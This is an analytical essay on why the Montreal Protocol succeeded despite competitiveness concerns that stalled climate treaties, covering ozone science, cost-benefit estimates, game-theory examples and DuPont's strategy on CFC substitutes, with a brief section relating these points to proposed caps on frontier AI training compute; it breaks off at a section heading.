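# Why the Montreal Protocol overcame competitiveness concerns that stalled climate agreements, and what this implies for limits on frontier AI

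## Ozone loss, climate change and the fear of losing business to rivals

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that first limited and later ended the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and cleaning solvents. Every state has joined the treaty, and competing companies in rival countries gave up a profitable product.

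Climate agreements seem to have started from a similar position. Greenhouse gases, above all the carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas, trap heat near the Earth's surface. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), counts seven similarities between ozone loss and climate change. For instance, both kinds of gas stay in the air for a very long time and come from many countries, and no state can solve either problem alone. The United States was a leading polluter in both cases, and probably the state whose choice mattered most. Yet by the time Sunstein wrote, world emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%, while greenhouse gas emissions were growing even in many of the rich countries that had promised to cut them. Global greenhouse gas emissions have kept growing since then, and fossil carbon dioxide emissions rose by about three-quarters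 between 1990 and 2024.

Climate talks have faced a competitiveness concern throughout, namely that a country or firm that accepts a limit will lose sales, jobs or investment to rivals that do not. Proposals to limit the most capable AI systems now face the same objection, so it matters why it failed to stop the ozone treaty and whether those reasons also apply to AI.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

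CFCs do not harm ozone near the ground. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) describes how they circulate there for decades without breaking down or reacting with other chemicals. This stability made them attractive to industry. They eventually drift into the high stratosphere, above most of the ozone, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it in the next reaction and is left unchanged, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Bromine, which comes partly from halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, destroys ozone in the same way but more efficiently.

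In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning that CFCs would destroy ozone, a loss that nobody had yet measured. In 1985, British Antarctic Survey scientists at the Halley Research Station reported that the ozone above them thinned sharply every spring, and NASA's satellites showed that the thinning covered the continent. The ozone "hole" is the area where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units, a measure of how much ozone is in a column of air. About 300 units is typical of the middle latitudes, and nobody had observed a value under 220 before 1979. The lowest reading of the year fell from 194 units in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

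Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica because of the cold. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's United Nations office, clouds form in the stratosphere there in winter and increase the destruction, and a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps the cold air.

### From Vienna to Kigali

Negotiations on an ozone treaty began in 1981, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), which covers the latest working-group talks. Governments agreed on a framework first and on limits two years later. Climate negotiators followed the same sequence, with a convention in 1992 and a protocol with targets in 1997.

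| Year | Agreement | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Cooperation on ozone monitoring, research and data; no cuts |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | First binding limits, on some CFCs and halons |
| 1990 | London Amendment and Adjustments | Turned the CFC cuts into a phase-out, added more chemicals, set up a fund for developing countries |
| 1992 | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | A shared aim of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere; no binding national cuts |
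| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | Binding emission targets for developed countries only; in force from 2005, without the United States |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | Each member sets its own climate target, with no penalty for missing it |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, CFC replacements that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

The Montreal Protocol's first requirements were modest. The 1987 text covered five CFCs and three halons. Developed countries had to hold their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. For halons, the treaty required only a freeze, from 1992. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its limit by closing a factory and importing the same chemical. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per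 person a year could delay these limits for ten years and increase their use in the meantime. The treaty calls them Article 5 countries, after the article that allows the delay.

A 50% cut would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept building up. The states that had joined the protocol quickly tightened its limits. They agreed in London in 1990 that developed countries would end CFC production and consumption by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline up to the start of 1996. Article 5 countries had until 2010. They also agreed in Copenhagen to limit HCFCs, which are CFC replacements that harm the ozone layer less.

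This was easier because the parties could speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment", which enters into force automatically. A government that had joined in 1987 for a 50% cut therefore became bound by a full phase-out without its legislature having to vote on the treaty again. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

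### The ozone layer in 2026

The parties have eliminated more than 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025). The main ones left are HCFCs, which must be completely phased out by 1 January 2030, though Article 5 countries may use a small amount (2.5% of their 2009–2010 average) until 2040 to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. The Kigali Amendment, which covers HFCs, had 173 ratifications in July 2026, compared with 197 for each of the earlier amendments, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

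The ozone layer is recovering slowly, and the size of a single year's hole is a poor guide to how fast. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) found that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, yet the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Emissions did not jump between the two years, but the polar vortex was unusually strong in 2026, which kept conditions right for ozone destruction over a wider area and for longer. Paul Newman, a veteran of NASA's ozone research, estimates that the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

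The level of ozone-depleting substances is a steadier measure. In the Antarctic stratosphere, it peaked around 2000 and has since declined by about a third relative to its level before the hole appeared, according to a US government scientist in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The 2022 international scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NASA now projects recovery over the Antarctic in the 2070s. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

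The rules have one sizeable gap. Companies may still make unlimited amounts of ozone-depleting substances as feedstock, or raw material for other chemicals (Reimann et al., 2026, *Nature Communications*). The exemption does little damage if almost nothing escapes, but Reimann and colleagues estimate that losses are typically 3.6% of production, compared with 0.5% in their reference case, and feedstock production has been rising. If that continues, they calculate, ozone recovery over the middle latitudes could come about seven years later (range 6 to 11).

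### Free riding, leakage, competitiveness and relative gains

People who say that a limit "just helps the competition" may mean any of four things, and a remedy for one may not address another. An invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose countries A and B each make 100 tonnes a year of a chemical like a CFC and sell all of it abroad. Each tonne earns the country that makes it $10,000 but does $6,000 of damage in each country, wherever it is made. The total damage exceeds the earnings by $2,000 a tonne, so both countries ought to stop. But each country bears only $6,000 of the damage from a tonne it makes, less than it earns, so both keep producing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does what is best for itself whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had made a binding agreement to stop.

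| What happens | Result for A ($ thousand a year) | Result for B ($ thousand a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep producing | −200 | −200 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| A stops, B carries on as before | −600 | +400 |
| A stops, B takes over half of A's customers | −900 | +600 |
| Both stop, B owns the patent on a replacement | 0 | +300 |

Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing its cost. If A stops and B carries on, B suffers half as much damage as before and keeps all its profit. B ends up $400,000 ahead without taking any customers from A. If B stopped too, it would be back at zero.

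Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves to places that don't restrict it. Suppose country A cuts its production of a chemical by 100 tonnes, and country B, which has no limit, makes another 50 tonnes for A's old customers. World production then falls by only 50 tonnes. The economist Scott Barrett, whose work Cass Sunstein draws on heavily, gives leakage more weight than Sunstein does in explaining why the Montreal and Kyoto protocols turned out so differently.

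The competitiveness concern is about who gets the money. When B takes over those 50 tonnes, A's producer has lost $1 million of profit, and half of it has gone to B. Workers and shareholders in A would object to that even if they cared nothing about ozone. Such a loss usually comes with leakage, but not always. If B won A's old customers with a harmless replacement, A would lose the business without any pollution moving. Fear of losing business can also block an agreement before anyone has lost a sale, even if the losses would have been small.

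A state's relative gain is how much more or less it gains than a rival. Suppose both countries stop producing, neither cheats, and B owns the patent on a replacement that earns it $300,000 a year. A is then $200,000 better off than if both had kept producing, and B is $500,000 better off. A's government would sign this deal if it looked only at its own country's welfare, but it may well refuse if it expects B to turn the extra money into market power or weapons. Better inspections or the inclusion of every producer would not change its mind, because it objects to what happens when the treaty works as intended.

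If the damage in A were instead $12,000 a tonne, A should stop production whether or not B does, because it would give up $1 million and avoid $1.2 million in damage. Sunstein argues that the United States likewise stood to gain from acting alone on ozone, so the Montreal Protocol was never a prisoner's dilemma for Americans. Leakage could still make A lose by going first. If B replaced half of what A stopped making, A would avoid only $600,000 in damage, less than the $1 million it gave up.

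### Four levers

A lever here is a feature of an industry or treaty that makes joining and complying more attractive than staying out. Four levers might explain the success of the ozone treaty. Only a few companies in a few countries produced CFCs, so a small group could negotiate most of the agreement and monitor one another. Substitutes were available or within reach, so a firm giving up CFCs could hope to sell its old customers something else. The treaty restricted trade with non-parties (states that had not joined), which closed off many of the markets that a country like B would have hoped to take over. Richer members also paid developing countries the incremental cost of complying, which is the extra cost of using a permitted technology instead of a restricted one.

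Sunstein argues instead that the treaty was such a good bargain for the United States that the four levers added little. The levers also mainly address free riding, leakage and the competitiveness concern. They do less to ease concerns about relative gains, and a substitute can make those concerns worse if one side owns it.

### Frontier AI and the fear of a rival

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make such a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, using thousands of linked specialised processors called AI chips. The total amount of calculation is the model's training compute, which is an obvious quantity for an agreement to cap. A company under a cap could lose customers to a foreign company with a better model, which is the usual competitiveness concern. But states also expect these models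 to help with weapons, intelligence, cyberattacks and scientific research, including research on AI itself. A government that holds back may therefore fear losing a war as well as a market, and may doubt that it could ever catch up. Even if both sides would obey a cap, a state that believes it is ahead has reason to refuse it, because its rival could keep advancing until it reached the same limit.

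## What the United States stood to gain from each treaty

Cass Sunstein gives the four levers only a minor role. He argues that the United States had the most influence on the outcome of both treaties, and that it acted on each treaty's costs and benefits for Americans. He thinks a rough sense of these was enough, and doesn't assume that senators studied the numbers. Voters and officials took skin cancer seriously, American industry put up little resistance to the ozone treaty, and both parties in Congress expected Kyoto to cost a lot and achieve little.

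He takes his ozone figures, which originated with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), from Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005). His Kyoto figures come from *Warming the World* (2000), by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Policy | Benefits to the US ($ billion) | Costs to the US ($ billion) | Net ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, all parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
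| The US alone makes the Montreal cuts | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol, all parties comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| The US alone makes the Kyoto cuts | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures are in 1990 dollars, but the effect of this is small compared with the gap between the two sets of figures. The zero in the last row reflects Sunstein's own rough assumption that American cuts alone would not noticeably reduce climate damage in the United States.

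Kyoto's cost to the United States depended on emissions trading, which lets a country pay for cheaper cuts elsewhere instead of making its own. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that cost at $91 billion with worldwide trading, $325 billion with trading only among countries that had targets, and $852 billion with no trading. Even the lowest figure is more than seven times the benefit to the United States. The benefit was small because, by their estimate, Kyoto would have lowered warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100. The treaty set no limits for developing countries, and its targets for developed countries were only slightly below their 1990 emissions.

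### Putting a price on skin cancer

Most of the expected benefit to Americans from the ozone treaty was fewer deaths from skin cancer. EPA projected that ozone loss would cause more than five million such deaths in the United States by 2165 if nobody limited CFCs, and about 200,000 if countries cut them by half. The same cut would reduce cataract cases from over 25 million to two million. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) also covers damage to crops, aquatic life and plastics, and damage from rising seas.

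Economists usually value an avoided death by asking what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $20 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $2 million to prevent one expected death. An agency would then count $2 million for each death a rule prevents.

The president's Council of Economic Advisers did a simpler version of EPA's calculation in May 1987, four months before governments signed the treaty. Its *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987) estimated that a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. Moore valued this benefit at about $1.3 trillion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, worth $106 billion. Moore wrote only that he had used standard assumptions,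 but his figures for both steps imply a value of about $1.3 million per death after discounting.

Discounting means counting a future benefit as worth less than the same benefit today, which matters a great deal when the deaths are decades away. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $138,000 now at a discount rate of 2% a year, but about $7,600 at 5%. According to DeCanio's *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003), officials recognised that choosing a rate was partly an ethical decision. They adopted a principle of intergenerational neutrality, which gives the welfare of future people the same weight as that of people alive now. Any reasonable comparison of costs and benefits then overwhelmingly favoured regulation. This is slightly hard to explain by self-interest, because a government that cared only about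 living voters would have ignored many of these deaths. Sunstein accepts that the low discount rate suggests some altruism, though only toward future Americans.

The projected five million deaths by 2165 average about 28,000 a year, more than three times the roughly 8,500 Americans a year that skin cancer was killing in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Loss Figures Sharply Raised; 200,000 More Deaths Likely*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, accuses EPA in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* of grossly overstating the risks of ozone loss and the benefits of its rules. Sunstein, building on a 1997 Canadian study, also gives a much lower estimate. He credits the treaty with preventing 333,500 skin cancer deaths worldwide by 2060, about a third of Moore's figure for the United States alone. Part of the gap is probably because Sunstein's estimate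 stops in 2060, before the worst of the projected ozone loss.

Still, even if EPA had overstated the treaty's benefits 170-fold, or the benefits of acting alone 65-fold, the United States would have broken even.

### Why ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma for Americans

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by refusing to cut, whatever the others do, yet all of them do better if everyone cuts than if nobody does. The table shows the American position, using the net figures above and simple arithmetic for the cases Sunstein leaves out.

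| Choice by the US | Others do not cut ($ billion) | Others cut ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the Montreal cuts | +1,352 | +3,554 |
| Refuses the Montreal cuts | 0 | about +2,200 |
| Makes the Kyoto cuts | −325 | −313 |
| Refuses the Kyoto cuts | 0 | up to +12 |

The United States gains $1,352 billion by cutting CFCs alone. If every other country cuts them, it gains $3,554 billion by joining and about $2,200 billion by staying out. The $2,200 billion figure assumes that American cuts are worth the same whatever other countries do. They may well be worth less once others have saved most of the ozone layer, but they cost only $21 billion, so the United States should still make them as long as their benefits exceed that. It therefore faces no dilemma, since it is better off cutting whether or not others do.

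Under Kyoto, the United States does better by staying out whatever other countries do. If they do nothing, it loses $325 billion by cutting emissions. If they comply, it loses $313 billion by joining and nothing by staying out. It also does worse if everyone complies than if nobody does, so its situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. On these figures, it had no reason to want the treaty even if it were certain that every other party would comply.

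Climate change may still be a prisoner's dilemma, and Sunstein thinks a better treaty, one that included developing countries and worldwide emissions trading, would benefit the world. If a treaty cost the United States $325 billion and saved it $500 billion, with only $100 billion of those savings coming from its own cuts, joining would leave it $175 billion better off than having no treaty. But it would gain $400 billion if it stayed out and everyone else complied, and lose $225 billion if it cut emissions alone.

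### What the White House papers show

In 1987, the Reagan administration acted as if the United States needed other countries to make cuts too. Officials prepared a set of papers for a White House meeting on 20 May, among them Hill (1987), *Discussion at today's Domestic Policy Council Meeting regarding Ozone*. The background paper says that unilateral regulation "would not be effective" in protecting the ozone layer. The long-range projections that Sunstein reports help to explain why.

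| Policy | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| The US cuts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

American cuts alone would have delayed ozone loss for some decades, which was worth a lot of money to the people alive then. But the cuts would have done almost nothing for anyone living in 2100, because by then other countries would have been producing most of the ozone-depleting chemicals.

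Competitiveness concerns also gave the United States a reason to want a treaty. Under a court order, EPA had until 1 December 1987 to publish a proposed decision on whether the United States needed further rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, and the law set a low threshold for action. American companies therefore faced a real prospect of limits that their foreign rivals would escape. The background paper lists avoiding this disadvantage as an important aim of an international agreement. Officials who accepted the cost-benefit case still wanted trade provisions, one of the four levers. The talking points with the 100-to-1 ratio include a request for provisions that would encourage countries to join and protect American competitiveness.

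The timing of the cost-benefit studies also limits how much they can explain. The State Department set out the American objectives, including an eventual cut of up to 95%, in November 1986, six months before Moore's memo. EPA's final analysis appeared in August 1988, after President Reagan had signed the ratification. Moore's study did help EPA win an argument with sceptics in the White House budget office, and one senior participant called it a major break, but it mostly helped defend a position the United States already held.

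Two treaties are also little evidence for a theory, as Sunstein admits. Montreal was good for both the United States and the world. By Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates, Kyoto was bad for both, with worldwide benefits of $96 billion and costs of at least $217 billion. A government that cared equally about everyone on Earth might also have joined Montreal and rejected Kyoto. Sunstein replies that the Council of Economic Advisers counted only American costs and benefits. That is fair evidence of how officials argued, at least inside the White House.

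### Did countries cut CFCs without being forced to?

If protecting the ozone layer was in many countries' own interest, they should have started before the treaty bound them. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested this idea in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, and Sunstein relies on their result. They treated ozone protection as a pure public good, which benefits every country and can't be withheld from those that contribute nothing. Economic theory predicts that if each country makes its best choice given what the others do (a Nash equilibrium), richer countries will usually contribute more.

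Murdoch and Sandler compared national income with cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s, using data from the World Resources Institute. They controlled for tastes, meaning how much each country wants a healthy ozone layer at a given income. Cuts rose almost in proportion to income, and they concluded that countries had acted in their own interest without cooperating. An earlier version of the paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, reports that income and two measures of taste explained most of the variation in cuts.

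Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that the institute had filled in much of the dataset with estimates, which showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the United Nations. The estimation method also seems to have created a false link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the reported figures, he rejected the positive, proportional relationship.

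In their reply, *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, Murdoch and Sandler (2009) defend the original data as the information that policymakers had at the time. They add that the reported figures could be distorted too, because big producers probably stockpiled CFCs before switching to substitutes. The first defence is rather weak. The original data may show what governments believed about one another's cuts, but the question here is how much they actually cut.

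Even with perfect data, rich countries that cut early because they expected the treaty would produce much the same pattern, since the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries later deadlines. Anticipation could also distort the baseline. In *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003) point out that a country expecting percentage cuts has a reason to raise production first, so that its cuts are measured from a higher level.

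Other economists disagree about what the treaty added. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation, and rejected the view that the treaty only recorded what countries would have done anyway. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, rejected free riding as an explanation for countries' ratification decisions. That finding fits Sunstein's account, but it would also fit a treaty whose levers had made free riding unattractive. The early cuts are therefore modest evidence for his account at best.

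### Why the others joined

Western Europe was also rich and had a large light-skinned population at risk of skin cancer, so a calculation like EPA's should have favoured strong controls there too. Yet the European Community wanted only a freeze. Together with Japan and the Soviet Union, it at first wanted the treaty to cover just two CFCs, according to the papers filed with Hill. Sunstein attributes the European position to a public that paid little attention to ozone in the early years and governments that listened to their chemical companies. Britain, for example, earned a good deal of foreign exchange from CFC exports.

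This is plausible, but it takes self-interest to mean mainly the health of the population in the American case and the profits of producers in the European case. An explanation that can switch between the two will fit almost any outcome. Sunstein also suggests that many countries would make large cuts only if others did, and that British industry came to see commercial opportunities in substitutes. These are reasons why an agreement and a substitute mattered, regardless of how much the treaty benefited Americans.

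American self-interest is even less able to explain why China and India joined. They used few CFCs but expected to need more, and they pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had caused over 90% of the problem. They also had less to gain, because skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people. Sunstein himself concludes that developing countries needed side payments, meaning money or technology that would leave them no worse off for joining. The United States had good reason to want them in the treaty, since about $2,200 billion of its $3,575 billion benefit depended on cuts by other countries. Its self-interest can explain why it was willing to push and pay for a worldwide treaty, but not, by itself, why the others agreed.

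National interest partly explains why the United States and China were reluctant to accept climate limits while Europe was enthusiastic. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5 °C of warming would cost the United States 0.45% of its GDP, China 0.22% and the richer European countries 2.83%, while Russia would gain. But India also accepted no limit, despite having the largest projected loss, at 4.93%. A country can refuse limits because it expects little damage or because its own cuts would do little to prevent that damage, and only the second reason points to a prisoner's dilemma.

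### If climate damage is worse than the estimates

Critics argued early on that estimates like Nordhaus and Boyer's were too low. The *Stern Review*, a British government study from 2006, put the possible cost of climate change at 5% to 20% of world GDP. Sunstein grants that higher damage or a lower discount rate could make emission cuts far more valuable. His point is about what American officials believed at the time, so later estimates do not refute it, though they do affect whether Kyoto really was a bad bargain.

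At a cost of $325 billion, Kyoto would break even for the United States only if its benefit were about 27 times larger. Higher damage estimates alone would not raise the benefit that much. For 3 °C of warming, the *Stern Review* gives a range for the United States from a gain of 1% of GDP to a loss of 1.2%, without fully counting extreme weather. The largest loss is less than three times Nordhaus and Boyer's figure for slightly milder warming. Lowering the discount rate could have a larger effect, since a cut from 5% to 2% makes damage a century away count about 18 times as much. Together, the two changes could raise the benefit enough for distant damage, but not for damage that comes sooner.

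Replies published with Sunstein's shorter 2008 version of the article raise further doubts. Daniel Magraw criticises cost-benefit analysis as unreliable and thinks governments may act on climate for other reasons. Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan suggest that Americans might support climate action as insurance against catastrophe. That argument does not depend on the most likely damage being large. Nordhaus and Boyer themselves estimate that catastrophic warming would cost the United States 22.1% of GDP.

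If these higher valuations are right, Kyoto resembles a prisoner's dilemma more than it resembles Montreal. The United States might gain from a treaty that every country obeyed, but its own cuts would make up a limited share of the total, and it would gain more if other countries cut emissions and it did not. Higher damage estimates therefore weaken the claim that Kyoto was a bad bargain, and they make trade restrictions, side payments and cheap substitutes more important to a climate agreement.

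## DuPont, its European rivals and the replacements for CFCs

The American public had a lot to gain from limits on CFCs, but the companies that made the chemicals fought limits for more than a decade because they stood to lose a product. By 1988, the largest of these companies had promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

### A few large producers

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers. The largest was DuPont, the American chemical company, which sold CFCs under the name Freon. According to Smith's (1998) study of the ethics of its CFC strategy, DuPont had 50% of the American market and 27% of the world market in 1985. It was also the only major producer with a strong position in the United States, Europe and Japan. Smith names four other companies with a place at the treaty negotiations: ICI in Britain, Atochem in France,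 Montefluos in Italy and Allied Signal in the United States.

DuPont was a major supplier of CFCs, but they brought in only about $600 million a year, or 2% of its sales. The original patents had expired in the 1940s, and CFCs had become a bulk commodity with low margins. In the late 1970s, DuPont's CFC business earned an after-tax operating profit of just 1.6% of sales.

### The 1978 aerosol ban

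After Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, DuPont argued that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation. It also said that industries relying on CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. But it promised, in newspaper advertisements and before Congress, to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health.

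Consumers did not wait for that evidence. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed. In 1978, the EPA banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential sprays. The ban cost consumers little because they could buy pump sprays and roll-on deodorants instead, but Smith reports that DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. The industry also had more factories than it needed, which made it hard to raise prices.

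A few other countries, including Canada and Switzerland, also banned CFC sprays. Dugoua (2023) notes in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that Germany called for a ban across the European Community, without success. European governments mostly relied on voluntary codes, and their producers continued to sell CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the US ban.

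This was the main American complaint against Europe, but American firms could have lost market share without losing customers to European firms. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so companies made them close to where they sold them. The ban had shrunk the American firms' home market but not their rivals'. If American and European firms each sell 100 tonnes at home and American demand falls to 50, the American share drops from a half to a third without any customer changing supplier.

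In 1983, the United States began asking other governments to ban CFC sprays as well. Sunstein points out that such bans would have benefited Americans at little or no extra cost to them. European leaders still doubted the science, and in 1985 they accused the United States of "scare-mongering".

### Why DuPont shelved its research

In the late 1970s, DuPont was spending $3 million to $4 million a year on developing CFC substitutes, but it had stopped by the early 1980s. Other manufacturers also ended their programmes around 1981, because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of new regulation.

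EPA had proposed in 1980 to extend its limits beyond sprays. To resist this, DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, was also unsympathetic to wider regulation. The scientific case seemed to weaken too, as the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4% in reports from 1982 and 1983.

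A company that developed a substitute in these conditions would have been selling a more expensive product that did the same job. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete" at that price. Continuing the research made commercial sense only if governments were going to restrict CFCs.

### DuPont accepts a limit

The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue. By then, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than offset the fall in their use in American spray cans. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to model what would happen if production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario and recommended holding production at its existing level.

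DuPont also expected regulation at home. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. A lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had led to the agency's deadline for a decision. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* describes that deadline as important leverage.

In September 1986, DuPont announced that it would support a limit on worldwide CFC emissions. Its position statement, DuPont (1986), says that neither the market nor regulation had given companies the incentive to bring substitutes to market. The company thought that with the right incentives it could introduce them in volume in about five years.

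### Why a cap can suit producers

A company can gain from a limit on its own product if the limit applies to its competitors too. Suppose several firms make the same chemical at a cost of $20 a unit, and customers will pay a price of P = 100 − Q dollars, where Q is the total number of units sold. Competition drives the price down to $20, so the firms sell 80 units and make no profit. If governments cap total output at 40 units, the price rises to $60 and the firms earn $40 a unit, or $1,600 in total.

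| Total output allowed | Price ($) | Industry profit ($) |
|---|---|---|
| No cap (firms sell 80) | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 60 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,200 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

The cap has the same effect as a cartel, but it is legal and governments enforce it. It works only if it covers every producer. If firms in another country can sell unlimited amounts at $20, the price falls back to $20 and the $1,600 profit disappears. Customers again buy 80 units, so the environment gains nothing. Even if the outside firms can supply only 20 units, the price falls to $40, the capped firms' profit halves to $800, and the outsiders earn $400. The capped firms would therefore want a treaty that binds their rivals, whether or not they cared about ozone.

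Profit peaks at a 50% cut, which is also the cut that governments agreed in Montreal. A complete ban brings it back to zero unless the firms have something else to sell. Suppose they can make a substitute for $50 a unit. Nobody will buy it while the old chemical costs $20. If governments ban the old chemical everywhere, the firms can sell 30 units of the substitute at $70 each and make a profit of $600. This requires the ban to cover all their rivals and the substitute to be hard enough to make that new competitors can't push its price down to $50.

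Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont saw its position much like this second case. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the cost of the two main CFCs. The substitutes were hard to make and required hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, which gave large companies with strong research departments an advantage. Customers were unlikely to resist the higher price for long, because the CFC was only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner.

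There is less evidence that DuPont wanted to profit from scarce CFCs. Smith reports that it kept its CFC prices down after the treaty, hoping to retain customers for its substitutes. Congress also taxed CFCs to capture some of the windfall. The cap was therefore worth more to DuPont as a way to create a market for those substitutes.

### The bargain between the United States and Europe

European producers thought that DuPont had changed its position because it had made a technical breakthrough. If so, a treaty would hand their customers to an American company, so they worried about relative gains as much as about lost sales. They reluctantly accepted a worldwide cap, but wanted it high enough to let output keep growing for a while. France, Italy and the United Kingdom led the European Community's early resistance to anything stronger.

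The American side was divided too. In 1987, the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least 50% and eventually the near-elimination of the chemicals. EPA and environmental groups wanted a phase-out within ten years. DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years and said publicly that the science justified a limit but not an immediate reduction. It accepted the treaty's 50% cut partly because American regulators might otherwise have imposed faster cuts. Its support also depended on assurances from American officials that nothing in the treaty would give European producers a competitive advantage.

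The treaty required equal percentage cuts from 1986 levels, with no credit for earlier reductions, which was probably easier for Europe. European companies could still make the cheap cuts in spray cans that Americans had made in the 1970s, while American companies had to start with refrigeration, foams and solvents.

Commercial interests do not fully explain why the Europeans gave way. According to Dugoua's summary of the account by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, the outcome was uncertain until the last minute. The United Kingdom, the strongest opponent of limits, handed over the European Community's rotating presidency during the talks. Germany, Denmark and Belgium, which favoured limits, then led for the European side. Reagan also overruled opponents within his own administration. Because there were only a few large producers, it was easier to find out what each would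 accept, but governments still had to decide whether to listen to them.

### Were the substitutes ready before the treaty?

A common explanation of the treaty's success is that industry already had substitutes. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement for Freon in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. The company applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives immediately before and after governments signed the treaty. HFC-134a became one of the main refrigerants, though it later turned out to harm the climate. Sunstein also says American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. If this is right, the treaty mostly formalized a change already under way.

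Benedick argued instead that the treaty pushed industry in directions it had considered impossible two years earlier. The two accounts differ partly over what counts as an available substitute. Chemists had known many of the relevant molecules for decades. These were similar to CFCs but contained hydrogen and less chlorine, or none. One of them, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. But before companies could use the others, including HFC-134a, whose formula was known in 1976, they had to test them for toxicity, find affordable ways to make them in bulk and redesign equipment.

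Smith's figures on research spending are also evidence against a hidden breakthrough. Between 1986 and 1988, while DuPont was assuring governments that substitutes were possible, its spending on developing them, relative to sales, was less than half the company's average for research. It reached that average only in 1988, after governments had signed the treaty. By 1993, the company had invested more than $500 million in alternatives.

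### Counting patents and papers

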